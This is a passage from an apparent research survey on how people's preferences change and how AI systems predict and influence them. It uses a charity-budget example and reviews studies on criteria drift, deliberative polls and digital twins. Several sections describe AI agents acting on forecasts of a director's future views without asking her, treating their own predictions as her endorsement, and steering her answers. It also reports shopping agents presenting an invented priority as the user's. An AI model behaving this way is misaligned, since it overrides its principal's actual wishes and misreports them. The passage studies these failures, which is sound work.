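where θ_T is the person's preference state at the end time T, D measures how dissatisfied they are with τ from that standpoint, and ε is the dissatisfaction allowed. Dissatisfaction is high if the person would then think some readily available change to the course of events would have been better.

Reflective endorsement alone would permit Bob's conversion, since the converted Bob approves of it. The constraint on beliefs could rule it out and distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, because conspiracy theories make Bob's beliefs less accurate, whereas a nudge to exercise need not mislead Diana. But someone has to decide what counts as a factual error and how much influence is too much, and *Constructive Alignment* leaves both choices open.

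### Endorsement by a predicted self

An AI has to act before the end time arrives, so it must predict the later standpoint. *Constructive Alignment* accepts this, and assumes that an AI can only infer preferences from what people say and do. But the constraint applies to what actually happens and to the person at the end of it. Suppose the charity tolerates a dissatisfaction of 2. If the agents predict a dissatisfaction of 1 and cut the clinic's grant, but the director's dissatisfaction in December turns out to be 5, they have broken the constraint even if their prediction was reasonable.

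The agents will find it harder to tell whether they have met the constraint if they show the director nothing. In December she is not unhappy about the clinic, because she has never considered it. The constraint depends on what she would think of an available alternative. To find out, someone has to describe the alternative to her, and reading about it may change her standards. The agents could avoid this by predicting what she would say without that exposure, but then nothing she says could test the prediction directly. For decisions that matter to her, it seems better to treat her informed answer as the test and accept that asking affects it.

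If a prediction could satisfy the constraint by itself, the agents would choose whatever they predicted she would endorse and then cite that prediction as proof that she did. So they can use her predicted standpoint to help choose a policy, but not to show that the policy met the constraint.

### A person who changes while the model stays the same

An AI that judges its actions by its own predictions risks *lock-in*, where its model of the principal keeps governing decisions because nothing can correct it. Lock-in can begin with an accurate model. When the agents restore a grant without asking the director, they can check that the money arrived but not whether the director would still have wanted it to, so they get no error signal for their predictions.

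As an illustration, suppose that the weight she gives to loyalty follows a random walk. In each period it moves up or down by a random amount with mean 0 and variance 1. The agents know the weight exactly at the start. Their best forecast is always the last value they knew, and the variance of their error equals the number of periods since they knew it. After 100 periods without checking, the error variance is 100, which means a typical error of about 10 units. If they consult her every 10 periods and she answers accurately, the variance returns to 0 each time and averages

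(0 + 1 + 2 + … + 9) / 10 = 4.5

Without checks, the variance averages 49.5 over the same 100 periods, eleven times as high. These numbers illustrate how unchecked errors accumulate and are not estimates of how fast anyone's preferences drift.

These results depend on the model's assumptions. If each of the director's answers had an error variance of 4 and the agents took it at face value, the average variance would be 8.5. Consulting her helps most when changes in her weight accumulate. If the weight instead tended to return to a known long-run level, closing a tenth of the gap each period, the variance without consultation would level off at about 5.3, and consulting her every 10 periods would reduce the average to about 2.8.

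The agents cannot rely on her complaints to reveal the drift. Suppose they are 80% confident that she would approve of a decision, and she would certainly object if she saw it and disapproved. If there is a 1% chance that she sees it, her silence should raise their confidence only to 80.2%. If the agents assumed she read everything, they would take her silence as proof that she approved.

An outdated model can also hold the person back. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, a user's values, V, and an assistant's model of them, M, are separate variables. The assistant updates its model by

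M(t+1) = (1 − λ) · M(t) + λ · V(t)

where λ sets how quickly it learns. Its influence pulls V towards M with strength α, while experience pulls V towards the values that suit the user's circumstances, E, with strength w. If E changes at a steady speed v, and one ignores friends and random exploration, these equations imply that the user ends up trailing behind by

E − V = (v / w) · (1 + α / λ)

With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.1, the user trails three times as far behind as they would without the assistant. Raising λ to 0.5 reduces this to 1.4 times. The user may not notice the lag, because in this model they trust an assistant that matches their values, even if those values no longer suit their circumstances. The paper calls this a trust trap. The model assumes that every environment has a best set of values, which is easier to accept for social coordination than for deep moral questions.

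*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes a similar loop across a whole population. Language models learn people's beliefs from data, repeat those beliefs to users, and then learn from what the users write. The hypothesis is that this loop could eventually lead the population to agree on false beliefs. It is still unclear how much people's tendency to explore new ideas would counteract this effect.

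### A model that changes while the person stays the same

The agents could try to keep up by predicting how the director's views will develop. This leads to lock-in in a different way. Suppose she wants 5% of the budget to go to old partners. The agents forecast that reading this year's list would raise her figure to 8%, and they allocate 8% without showing her the list. Next year they start from 8%, forecast that a year of visiting clinics would raise it to 11%, and allocate that. By the fifth year they are allocating 20%, while the director, who has read no lists and visited no clinics, still wants 5%.

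All of these forecasts could be correct. The director might have moved to 8% if she had read the first list, and to 11% after a year of visits. The agents' mistake is to treat revisions that exposure would have caused as revisions that happened. They now serve a hypothetical director with five years of experience that the real one never had. In the notation above, the agents are updating M from M when they should be updating it from V.

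Errors can also build up, because each forecast starts from the previous one. If exposure would have raised the director's figure by only two points a year, then after five years the agents' figure would be five points higher than the one she would have reached even with exposure.

A defender of idealized preferences might welcome the 20% budget because the director would want it if she knew her partners better. This reply is good when the agents can point to a fact she lacks, but weaker when her approval would depend on attachments formed during the visits. Each step also adds to what Yudkowsky called distance, so she would find the budget increasingly hard to recognise as her own. When she finally reads it and objects, the agents may attribute her objection to inexperience.

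They could avoid this by keeping a record of what she wants now, based only on what she has said and done, separate from their forecasts of what she would want after seeing particular cases. They could use the forecasts to help decide what to raise with her, and the record to limit what they do without her.

An agent can start serving an imaginary principal without a long chain of forecasts. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested shopping agents with requests that treated two preferences as equally important, such as a laptop's lightness and its battery life. The agents bought the product that did best, among those they had inspected, on the preference named first in 45 of 50 runs with one order and 41 of 50 with the other. In their explanations, they presented this priority as the user's own. A shopper who saw only the laptop would not know that the agent had invented the priority.

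### The influence of choosing what to show

Showing the director more is only a partial solution, because exposure also changes people, sometimes for the worse. *Constructive Alignment* reviews research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, and stuck with failing projects because they had already invested in them. A director who has approved a failing grant may defend it longer than one who has never heard of it. In that case, an AI working from her calmer judgments might serve her better than her own revision would. Conversations with AI can also measurably shift people's views, so the agents could change hers while helping her review the list.

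Recommender systems, which choose the videos, products or news that a site shows each user, have this kind of influence all the time. In *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025) model a system that assumes people's tastes are fixed, even though its recommendations pull their tastes towards what it shows them. Under some conditions, the system still learns what people like. But if it mostly repeats what has worked before and rarely tries anything else, it can polarise people's tastes. Ashton and Franklin (2022) point out in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that a recommender can also predict its users better by making them more predictable.

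Consultation can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the agents predict that the director wants 15% for old partners, when she really wants 5%. If their presentation moves her halfway to the forecast, she will answer 10%, and they will record an error of 5 points when the true error was 10. If it moves her all the way, they will record no error. The random-walk illustration assumed that asking leaves her preferences unchanged, so it overstates how much consultation helps when the questions are leading. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) studies a related kind of influence, used deliberately to make the preferences people express match more closely the models that learning algorithms assume.

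Some influence is welcome. Ashton and Franklin give the example that one of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. They call such preferences about one's own preferences *meta-preferences*, and argue that only these can separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones. A system that could predict how a recommendation would change someone might ask for consent first, much as film ratings warn viewers about what they will see. They acknowledge that the system might manipulate people's meta-preferences instead. They also suggest that a system show people its current model of their preferences. The director could then read that, according to the agents' model, she wants a fifth of the budget to go to old partners, and could reject this in seconds without reviewing forty grants.

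*Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) adds that people care how their preferences change, and may welcome changes that come from learning but not from addiction. It also argues that idealized preferences depend on meta-preferences. The usual conditions for idealizing preferences, such as calm reflection, suit people who trust what they think when they are calm. Other people feel that their true preferences emerge in more emotional and active parts of their lives. An AI that predicted the director's reflective judgment without knowing how much authority she gave that judgment could predict correctly and still serve her badly. Franklin and colleagues also warn that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference.

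Showing the director decisions always influences her, but hiding them does too, because the grants themselves shape her later experience. Carroll and colleagues define influence relative to what would happen if the AI did nothing, and concede that doing nothing can be hard to define. In this case, the agents have to list the grants in some order. But if the director can see what they have chosen to show her, she can ask for something else or consult someone outside the charity.

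The agents could limit their influence by choosing some of the cases at random, so that they could not pick only those that supported their forecasts. They could also record each forecast before she saw the case and hide it until she had answered, which would make it harder to talk her into agreeing. A random sample of the charity's decisions would be mostly small matters such as printing contracts, so she would also need to set a rule for which large or irreversible decisions always reached her.

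## Experiments on how people change their standards when they see concrete cases

In the formal models, the charity's agents know or guess how reading a list or visiting a clinic will change what the director wants. How hard such changes are to predict in practice depends on how much people's standards change when they see real cases, and on how much of that change is more than noise. Several recent experiments provide evidence on this. In most of them, people judged the same kind of thing more than once.

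### Criteria drift

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes EvalGen, a tool that helps developers check the output of language models. Nine practitioners who used language models in commercial products tried it. Most worked on an assigned task, checking the names of people, companies and other entities that a model had picked out from 100 tweets. EvalGen suggested criteria for a good answer, which participants could edit or delete. They then gave individual outputs a thumbs up or down, and the tool searched for automatic checks that matched their grades. Sessions lasted 45 to 75 minutes, and participants thought aloud as they worked.

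The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they had to grade outputs to find out what their criteria were. Shankar and colleagues called this *criteria drift*. Five of the nine participants added criteria when they saw new types of bad output, and five changed what an existing criterion meant. Two participants began with a rule that every extracted entity must be a proper noun, and failed any output that broke it. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted the rule to require only that most entities be proper nouns. Another participant noticed that some outputs kept the hashtag in "#Nike" while others gave plain "Nike", and had to rethink the purpose of the rule about hashtags.

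An AI might predict the first kind of drift fairly well, because it can read the outputs and list the ways they go wrong. The second kind looks harder to predict, because the two participants relaxed their rule in response to this particular model's outputs and might have kept it if the model had been better. To predict their final standard, an AI would have to know which cases they would see.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that longer sessions would have settled the criteria. They compare their participants to teachers who revise a marking scheme as they grade assignments, and to judges, who keep meeting cases that existing rules don't cover. The study had nine participants and no comparison group, so it shows that criteria drift happens among experienced developers but provides little evidence of how common it is elsewhere.

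### Fitting the standard to the sample

People might also fit their criteria to whatever they happen to be shown. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) raise this possibility in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, after a study of ten experts (five dietitians and five mathematics teachers) and ten lay people who had used such services. Each participant wrote criteria for answers to three requests, such as one for advice on losing weight, first from the request alone and again after reading three answers from different language models. Before seeing any answers, the dietitians wrote no criteria about whether an answer was easy to understand, but afterwards they wrote an average of 4.2.

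Some of the additions look like discoveries. One dietitian read an answer that recommended potentially harmful diets and added a rule against them. Others look more like imitation. One answer opened by saying whether a cereal was a good choice for the user, and a dietitian then made this a requirement. Szymanski and colleagues compare the effect to overfitting, in which a statistical model learns the peculiarities of its training data and then does badly on new data.

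Researchers could test for this by showing different batches of answers to two randomly chosen groups. If both groups reached the same criteria, the answers probably helped them notice standards that they already held or would have reached in many other ways. If the groups reached different criteria, the particular answers they saw largely shaped those criteria. Neither of these studies made that comparison.

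Szymanski and colleagues want experts to write down their criteria before they see any output, so that their professional standards come first, and to return later for a slow review. One participant in the EvalGen study, by contrast, thought the tool should force everyone to look at 20 examples before choosing criteria. The charity director has reason to do both. If she had written down in advance what a good budget looks like, she would probably have left out loyalty. But if she decides how much loyalty matters while looking at a list that omits one old partner, she may give it too much weight.

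Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Keeping Score?*, had an AI examine the cases first. Their system, Attune, compares records in pairs, for instance the injuries of two patients, and gives reasons for ranking one above the other. It then collects the reasons into a list of criteria and works out rules that connect the criteria to scores. Eight experts in healthcare, law, education and AI evaluation each used it on one task for 35 to 40 minutes. They checked the list near the start. Five of them added one or two criteria and five removed one to three, but they rarely returned to the list after that.

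This suggests that an AI that has read all the records can name most of the distinctions that matter before the expert runs into them, if the records contain those distinctions. In an earlier study by the same team, 12 practitioners using an ordinary chat interface found their criteria piecemeal. But Chopra and colleagues did not design Attune as a test of criteria drift, and no group did the same tasks without it. The experts may also have accepted the list because it was already in front of them.

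The experts also kept revising, and spent most of their remaining effort on how the criteria should combine into a score. While reading a lease with penalties of $100,000 a day, one expert decided that every lease with such severe penalties should get the lowest score. The director's agents might likewise notice that length of partnership sets the clinic apart from other grants, and put it on a list for her. But how much of the budget a partnership's length should be worth seems harder to settle before she has looked at some cases.

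### Changed reasoning or noise

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) measured how often people reverse a moral judgment. The researchers asked members of the public to choose which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including the number of dependent children, the years of life a transplant would add, past violent crimes and time on the waiting list. Participants made 60 choices per session in up to five sessions, with up to three days between sessions. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and the positions of the patients so that people would not recognise the repeated pairs.

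Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 completed at least three sessions and passed all the attention checks. On average, they gave an answer other than their usual one between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less so when the features favoured different patients.

Given these figures, even an AI that knew everyone's usual answer would get 6% to 20% of the responses wrong. Researchers therefore often compare a predictor with a *test-retest benchmark*, which is how often people repeat their earlier answers. If asked the same question twice, someone who departs from their usual answer 20% of the time, independently on each occasion, will give two different answers 32% of the time.

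Keswani and colleagues argue that the reversals were not only random noise. People reversed their choices more often when they found a pair difficult, considered more features, or took longer to decide. But the link with difficulty is weak evidence, because noise alone would produce it. Under the Boltzmann model of noisy choice, a person with fixed preferences reverses more often when the options are close in value. If β is 1, a gap of 2.75 units of utility between the patients gives a reversal rate of 6%, and a gap of 1.39 units gives 20%. A person with fixed preferences could therefore produce both the lowest and the highest reversal rates observed.

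Other parts of the study come closer to separating noise from a lasting change in reasoning. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each person's choices in each session and compared the models' predictions for 10,000 random pairs of patients. The models agreed less when more time had passed between sessions, although the correlation was small (−0.12). A constant level of noise would not have this effect. The design also allows a more direct check, because each repeated pair appeared twice per session. Noise should cause as many reversals within a session as between sessions, while a lasting change in reasoning should cause more between sessions.

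The researchers then split people at the median on two measures: how consistently they answered the repeated pairs and how stable the models fitted to their sessions were.

| Answers to repeated pairs | Models of each session | People | Pattern over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied more and more on the features they cared about most |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Did the same, but started with more features |
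| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept using many features in much the same way |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Kept using many features but changed how much each one counted |

People in the last group were the hardest to predict. When an AI model was trained on one person's choices, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the last group than for the first. The gap was 5 points for a language model trained on everyone's choices together, but that model did worse for all four groups. Some gap is inevitable, because nobody can reliably predict a person who answers the same question differently from day to day. For three of the four sessions that the researchers trained on, predictions for the last group also tended to get worse as people made more choices after the session. This decline is more informative than the gap, because one would expect it if people's priorities were changing.

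But we can't tell from the choices why anyone changed. People in the first two groups came to rely on fewer features. They may have grown tired and started taking shortcuts, or they may have worked out what mattered to them. An AI should follow their earlier, fuller judgments if they were tired and their later ones if they had worked out what mattered, but their choices could be exactly the same either way. Keswani and colleagues see this as a basic limit on learning preferences from choices, and want researchers to collect people's reasons as well. That should help, although people do not always decide the way they say they do. The changes also happened within about two weeks, among lay people deciding about imaginary patients, so they may be weak evidence of how a surgeon's views change over a career.

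Real changes of view are also hard to distinguish from noise when scientists judge research proposals. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers at Duke University rate an idea from a published paper, mixed in with AI-generated ideas, and then rate it again a median of 23 days later. The average score rose by 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 10, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 1.01. Individual scores varied so much that one person's rating would have to change by about 4.4 points to be confidently called a real change of view. Noise could therefore account for the result, despite the paper's title. How much importance the researchers gave to qualities such as originality and clarity did not detectably change.

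Zhang and colleagues also tuned an AI to the first round of ratings and had it choose ideas for the second. The newly chosen ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the first set, but the unchanged idea, which people rated in both rounds, rose by 0.44. Subtracting that rise left a difference of −0.16, with an interval from −0.77 to 0.45, which is too wide to rule out a modest real improvement. The director's agents could make a similar comparison by occasionally showing her a grant she had judged before, to estimate how much of her apparent change of mind was a more generous mood.

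### What deliberation does to opinions

The participants in these experiments mostly judged alone. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample of the public, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) analyses two large online deliberative polls held with Meta. The 2022 poll, on the metaverse, had 6,342 participants from 32 countries. The 2023 poll, on generative AI, had 1,529. Both polls had control groups who answered the two surveys without deliberating.

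Goyal and colleagues wanted to know whether deliberation changes who agrees with whom. They took every pair of participants and checked whether the one who had supported a proposal more strongly before the discussion still did so afterwards. Kendall's rank correlation summarises the answer:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

If everyone becomes more supportive by the same amount, τ is 1, because the order of people from least to most supportive stays the same. Lower values mean that the order changed more, which the researchers call *opinion mixing*. Deliberation produced more opinion mixing than the control condition on 69 of 71 questions in 2022 (97%) and on 41 of 44 in 2023 (93%).

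The effect was consistent but small. In 2022, the median τ was 0.248 for people who deliberated and 0.296 for the controls. The share of reversed pairs is (1 − τ)/2, so about 38% of pairs changed order after deliberation, compared with 35% among people who only took the survey twice. In 2023, the figures were 34% and 31%. Rankings therefore changed almost as much without deliberation as with it. Some of the controls may have reconsidered the issues by themselves, and others may have answered carelessly. An AI trained only on before-and-after surveys of people who deliberated would count much of this change as an effect of the discussions.

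Rules of thumb about the direction of change would not help the AI much either. Among those who deliberated in 2022, disagreement grew on 28 of the 71 questions and shrank on the other 43, whereas it shrank on nearly every question among the controls.

In a third poll, with 617 participants at American colleges and universities, a language model rated 6,232 statements from the discussions for how far they supported the proposal under debate, on a scale from 0 to 2. Where the average statement was one unit more supportive, the group's opinion moved about 1.6 points further in favour on a scale from 0 to 10. Even participants who had said nothing on the topic moved by about 1.2 points. The link was stronger when speakers backed their points with examples or anecdotes, but Goyal and colleagues did not find that new ideas strengthened it. These are correlations, and a group that had already come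 to favour a proposal while reading the briefing would also speak more favourably about it. If what people hear does change their opinions, an AI would have to predict both the conversation and how the person would respond to it.

### Conversation with an AI

Talking with a language model is a cheaper way for people to reconsider their views. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) compared the effects of such conversations with those of four earlier deliberative polls in the United States. They assigned each of 4,088 American participants to one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and to one of 12 topics, which together covered 65 policy proposals. Three quarters of the participants discussed their topic with the model, for about ten minutes on average. The rest talked to it about travel.

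About 44% of those who discussed a topic said the conversation had changed their views. Across the proposals, the average shifts in opinion were positively correlated with the shifts in the original polls, both for questions about American politics (p = 0.02) and for those about chatbots (p = 0.01). The travel group showed no such correlation, so just using a chatbot or answering the questions twice does not seem to explain the result. The six models had very similar effects, even though participants liked some much better than others.

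Conversations with AI barely changed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans, whereas deliberation in the earlier polls had shrunk it by 0.31 points on the 0-to-10 scale. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may be more likely than a political opponent to tell users what they want to hear, but they did not test this explanation.

The correlation is between average shifts on whole proposals, so it does not show that a particular participant moved as they would have in a deliberative poll. An AI acting for one director would need to know that. Instead of predicting her revised view, the AI could hold a similar conversation with her. Ten minutes of discussion would give her a chance to change her own mind with far less effort than a full poll, although the AI would then influence the change.

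### Whether the later view is better

Hewitt and colleagues treat resemblance to deliberation as a provisional sign that an AI's influence is good. Deliberative polls expose people to balanced information and to people who disagree with them, and participants can accept the process as fair without agreeing on the right answer. The researchers acknowledge that somebody has to choose the briefing materials, and that the ideal behind the polls comes from Western liberal democracy, which people from other traditions may not share. They add that an AI might sometimes influence people for the better by leading them somewhere a poll would not have, and they advise against training models to match the polls.

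The EvalGen study also does not show whether the drift in participants' criteria was an improvement. The two participants who relaxed their rule about proper nouns may have realised that it was too strict, or they may have lowered their standards to what the model could do. The experiment could not distinguish these explanations, because its only measure of a good criterion was the participants' own later opinion.

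The clearest improvements come when people learn that they had a fact wrong. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension that asks people to rate a conversation with a language model, then asks again after a related event, such as a booking confirmation for a trip they had discussed. Over two weeks, eight participants gave second ratings for 71 conversations. Their trust in the answers changed (p = 0.045), mostly downwards, which they attributed to things like checking other sources or reconsidering their options. Someone who trusts an answer less after finding a mistake in it has better grounds for their rating than before. But the sample was tiny, trust was one of several ratings, and nobody gave second ratings without a related event for comparison. The extension also could not confirm that people had acted on the advice. Still,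 this is one of the few studies that question people after the consequences have begun, since most experiments only have them read about a case.

When no fact is at stake, an experimenter could show people their earlier and later judgments side by side and ask which they stand by. Keswani and colleagues suggest something similar for participants who weigh many features each time. An AI could follow a person's current preferences, point out where their answers to the same pair of options conflict, and let them decide which answer was the mistake.

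### Predicting one's own reactions

If exposure is too burdensome, the agents could ask the director to imagine reading the list without the clinic. Research on *affective forecasting*, people's predictions of their own future feelings, suggests that imagining is a weak substitute. In a 1998 study, the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues asked assistant professors how happy they would be in the years after a decision on tenure (a permanent academic post). They expected being denied tenure to hurt for much longer than it seemed to have hurt former colleagues who had been denied it. In 2003 Elizabeth Dunn, Timothy Wilson and Gilbert reported that students overestimated how much their assigned university housing would affect their happiness a year later. The students had focused on the large differences between the buildings and thought too little about social life, which varied less.

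The usual explanation is that people focus on the event and forget both the rest of their lives and their own ability to cope. Healthy people may do the same when they imagine a serious illness. Linda Levine and colleagues argued in 2012 that part of the error comes from how researchers ask the question. Participants asked how they will feel in general may instead answer how they will feel about the event, which they predict more accurately. Wilson and Gilbert disputed this, and the size of the bias remains less certain than the early experiments suggested.

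The strongest psychological evidence for outside prediction comes from *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice* (Gilbert, Killingsworth and colleagues, 2009). Women students predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. Some saw the man's profile and photograph, while others saw only how much one woman they did not know had enjoyed her date with him. Predictions based on the stranger's rating had errors about half as large. The pattern was the same in a second experiment, in which 88 students predicted how they would feel about an evaluation from a peer. Participants nonetheless believed that information about the event itself would make their predictions more accurate.

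An AI could extend this method by drawing on many people's reactions. Suppose reactions to an event vary across people with variance σ². If you predict your own reaction from that of one randomly chosen stranger, the average squared error is 2σ². If you use the average reaction of a very large group, it falls to about σ². An AI with thousands of reports could therefore roughly halve the squared error without knowing anything about you, and it might do better by finding people who resemble you. Your own forecast would be more accurate than the group average only if its average squared error were below σ².

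How useful this is depends on how much people differ. Students probably react similarly to the same five minutes with the same man, so σ² is small. Charity directors may disagree widely about what an old partnership is worth, and few have funded one particular clinic for eleven years. The 2009 experiments also used reports from people who had been through the experience, whereas an AI that has only descriptions of an event is in a position closer to that of the women who saw the profile. The women with the stranger's rating still made the forecast themselves, so the result supports giving people such information at least as much as it supports acting on it for them.

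These experiments also measured how people felt, which can differ from what they want. The research on affective forecasting suggests that if the agents dropped the clinic, the director would get over it sooner than she expects. An AI could predict this correctly from the experience of other directors. But she might be content by December and still think the charity should have kept its old partner.

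## Tests of how well AI predicts the views people already hold

To predict how the charity director will change her mind, an AI needs some idea of what she thinks now. Researchers test this first step with *digital twins*, language models given data about a real person and asked to answer questions as that person would.

### Building a twin

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, built AI twins of 1,052 American adults. Each participant talked with an AI interviewer for about two hours. The interviewer followed a script that sociologists had written for another project and added its own follow-up questions. The interview began with the participant's life story, then covered work, family, health, money and politics. Participants spoke an average of about 6,500 words. They then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running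 survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances, took a personality test and played games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

To make a twin, the researchers put the person's whole transcript into a language model's prompt and told the model to imitate that person. They used the same model for everyone, so only the transcript differed. The 2024 version used GPT-4o. A revision in November 2026 used Claude Opus 5.5 and also tested twins that received the person's survey answers.

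A fair test must withhold the answers that the twin has to predict. Park and colleagues removed each survey question from the twin's data before asking it, and dropped 27 questions that were too close to something in the interview. The interview transcripts still contained the answer to about one question in ten and gave a basis for inferring it for about four in ten. For example, if a participant mentions being a full-time student, the model can infer that they probably have no supervisor at work.

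### What the 85% figure means

The best-known result from 2024 is that the twins reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. The twins matched 68.85% of the participants' first answers. When the participants took the survey again, they matched 81.25% of their own first answers. The figure is the ratio of the two:

68.85 / 81.25 ≈ 0.85

On 100 questions, then, a typical twin gets about 69 right and 31 wrong. Dividing by the test-retest benchmark allows for people's own inconsistency.

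The ratio makes a predictor that knows very little look better than it is. In the 2026 revision, participants repeated 79.5% of their answers. Always giving the most common answer to each question would have matched 59.3% of their answers without using any information about the individual, for a ratio of 75%. The last column of this table therefore shows each method's improvement over the most common answer, as a percentage of the gap between that baseline and participants' own consistency.

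| What the prediction uses | Answers matched | Divided by 79.5% | Share of the distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| The commonest answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Basic demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| The interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| The interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

Demographic facts such as age, race and party barely helped, but the interview and survey answers together covered two thirds of the distance. This is good evidence that a twin can learn about a particular person. Every kind of twin did better with Claude Opus 5.5 than with the older GPT-4o, but adding the interview and survey answers to a demographic description raised accuracy by about 12 percentage points with both models.

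The ratio of an AI's accuracy to a person's own consistency can exceed 100%. Someone who departs at random from their usual choice between two options 20% of the time would give the same answer twice only 68% of the time. An AI that always predicted their usual choice would match 80% of their answers, for a ratio of 118%.

### Why the score counts a change of mind as noise

People may answer differently after two weeks because they misread a question, because they were never sure, or because their views have changed. The score doesn't distinguish between these reasons. Suppose the director answers 100 questions in June and repeats 80 of her answers two weeks later. Of the other 20, ten were slips and ten were real changes of mind. Twin A matches 70 of her June answers, including the ten on which she later changed her mind, and scores 70/80, or 0.875. Twin B gives the same answers as A except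 on those ten, where it correctly predicts her new answers. Because the researchers compare twins with people's first answers, these ten predictions count as errors, and B scores only 60/80, or 0.75.

Twin A would look even better if the director changed more of her answers. If she repeated only 70 of her June answers, A would get a perfect score of 70/70 even though it predicted none of her revisions.

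The benchmark amounts to a forecast of no change. A forecast that the director would repeat all her June answers would be right 80% of the time, which is her own consistency. Its 20% error is the *no-change baseline*, which an AI has to beat to show that it can predict revisions. A twin with a ratio below 1 will usually do worse than this baseline, unless it matches people's second answers better than their first.

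This doesn't weaken the study as a test of existing views. Park and colleagues argue that few of these attitudes should change in two weeks, and they did nothing during that time to change anyone's mind. But for the same reason, even a perfect score would not have shown that a twin could predict what the director will think after reading the list of grants.

### Predicting choices without knowing the person

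A language model can sometimes predict people's preferences without any data about them. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, showed Americans pairs of life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. Each story described a person's work, family, income and friendships, and ended with their death between the ages of 60 and 90. The analysis covered 29,748 choices by 2,907 people, weighted to resemble the adult population. GPT-5.4 chose between the same stories before the researchers had published any results it could have copied.

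Two people who saw the same pair of lives made the same choice 61% of the time (a correlation of 0.22). GPT-5.4's choice matched a person's about 66% of the time when it answered immediately (0.33) and 68% when it reasoned first (0.36), so it predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. People who saw a pair again four weeks later repeated their own choice 74% of the time (0.49).

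The model could have this advantage just by knowing what most people prefer. In an average pair, about 71% of people chose the more popular story. If every pair split this way, someone who always named the popular story would be right 71% of the time, but two random people would agree only 59% of the time (0.71² + 0.29²). Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.4 picked the story most people truly prefer in 86% of pairs, or 92% when it reasoned first. Giving it each respondent's age, gender, marital status, number of children and answers to eight questions about matters such as risk, money and long life made no meaningful difference. The researchers say they cannot establish whether the model can reveal specific individuals' preferences.

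A health department deciding how much people value longer lives could use this kind of prediction, but it is riskier for the director. After allowing for noise, Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that about 20% of people prefer the less popular story in an average pair, and a model that follows the majority mispredicts those people's preferences. A director who has kept an inefficient clinic in her budget for eleven years could easily be in the minority on how much loyalty is worth.

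### Showing an AI what you want

In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) found that an AI can learn something about individuals from their past choices. They had 267 Americans choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs and then write instructions for an AI that would make similar choices for them. The participants then chose from 13 new pairs themselves. Both their own choices and the AI's could affect their earnings, so they had reason to choose carefully and write useful instructions.

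Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 65% of the new choices when it knew nothing about the participant. With the written instructions it predicted 71%, and with the 13 earlier choices 74%. A standard economic model of risk-taking, fitted to the same earlier choices, reached 75%, so the AI used the choices about as well as a specialised method did. Two earlier choices improved its predictions as much as the written instructions did, provided they were not choices that nearly everyone would make the same way.

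The participants' instructions seem to have fallen short because people found it hard to describe what they wanted. When Claude wrote a description of each participant based on their 13 choices, an agent using that description predicted 73% of their new choices. Claude's descriptions were about six times as long as the participants' and mentioned expected value more often. Participants whose choices departed most from the standard theory of rational choice lost the most by relying on written instructions, perhaps because their preferences were harder to put into words.

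The director's past renewals might likewise have revealed a loyalty that her written instruction left out. But Ellis and Huang designed the new lotteries to resemble the old ones, and the experiment took 27 minutes on average. The director has probably never had to choose directly between the clinic and vaccinations, so the agents would have to extrapolate much further from her record.

Participants were also bad at telling which agent served them better. Among those for whom one agent did better than the other, 56% chose the better one, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. The model also affected what an agent did when a participant's instructions and past choices pointed to different predictions. Agents given both followed the instructions 67% of the time if they ran on Claude, but only 49% of the time if they ran on GPT-5.4. The director might therefore get a different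 budget from each model, depending on whether it gave more weight to her instructions or her past choices.

### When twins meet new questions

Twins do much worse when the questions are unlike anything in their data. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested twins built from Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of more than 2,000 Americans' answers to over 500 questions each about their personality, reasoning, finances and background. In an earlier test, twins built from this dataset had predicted held-out answers with 72% accuracy, which was 88% of the rate at which people repeated their own answers. Of the same people, 1,784 then took part in 19 new studies, which measured 164 outcomes, such as how willing they were to share a news article or accept hiring by algorithm. The twins, which ran mainly on GPT-4.1, answered the same questions.

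To score each answer, the researchers subtracted the gap between the twin and the person, as a share of the scale:

accuracy = 1 − |twin's answer − person's answer| / length of scale

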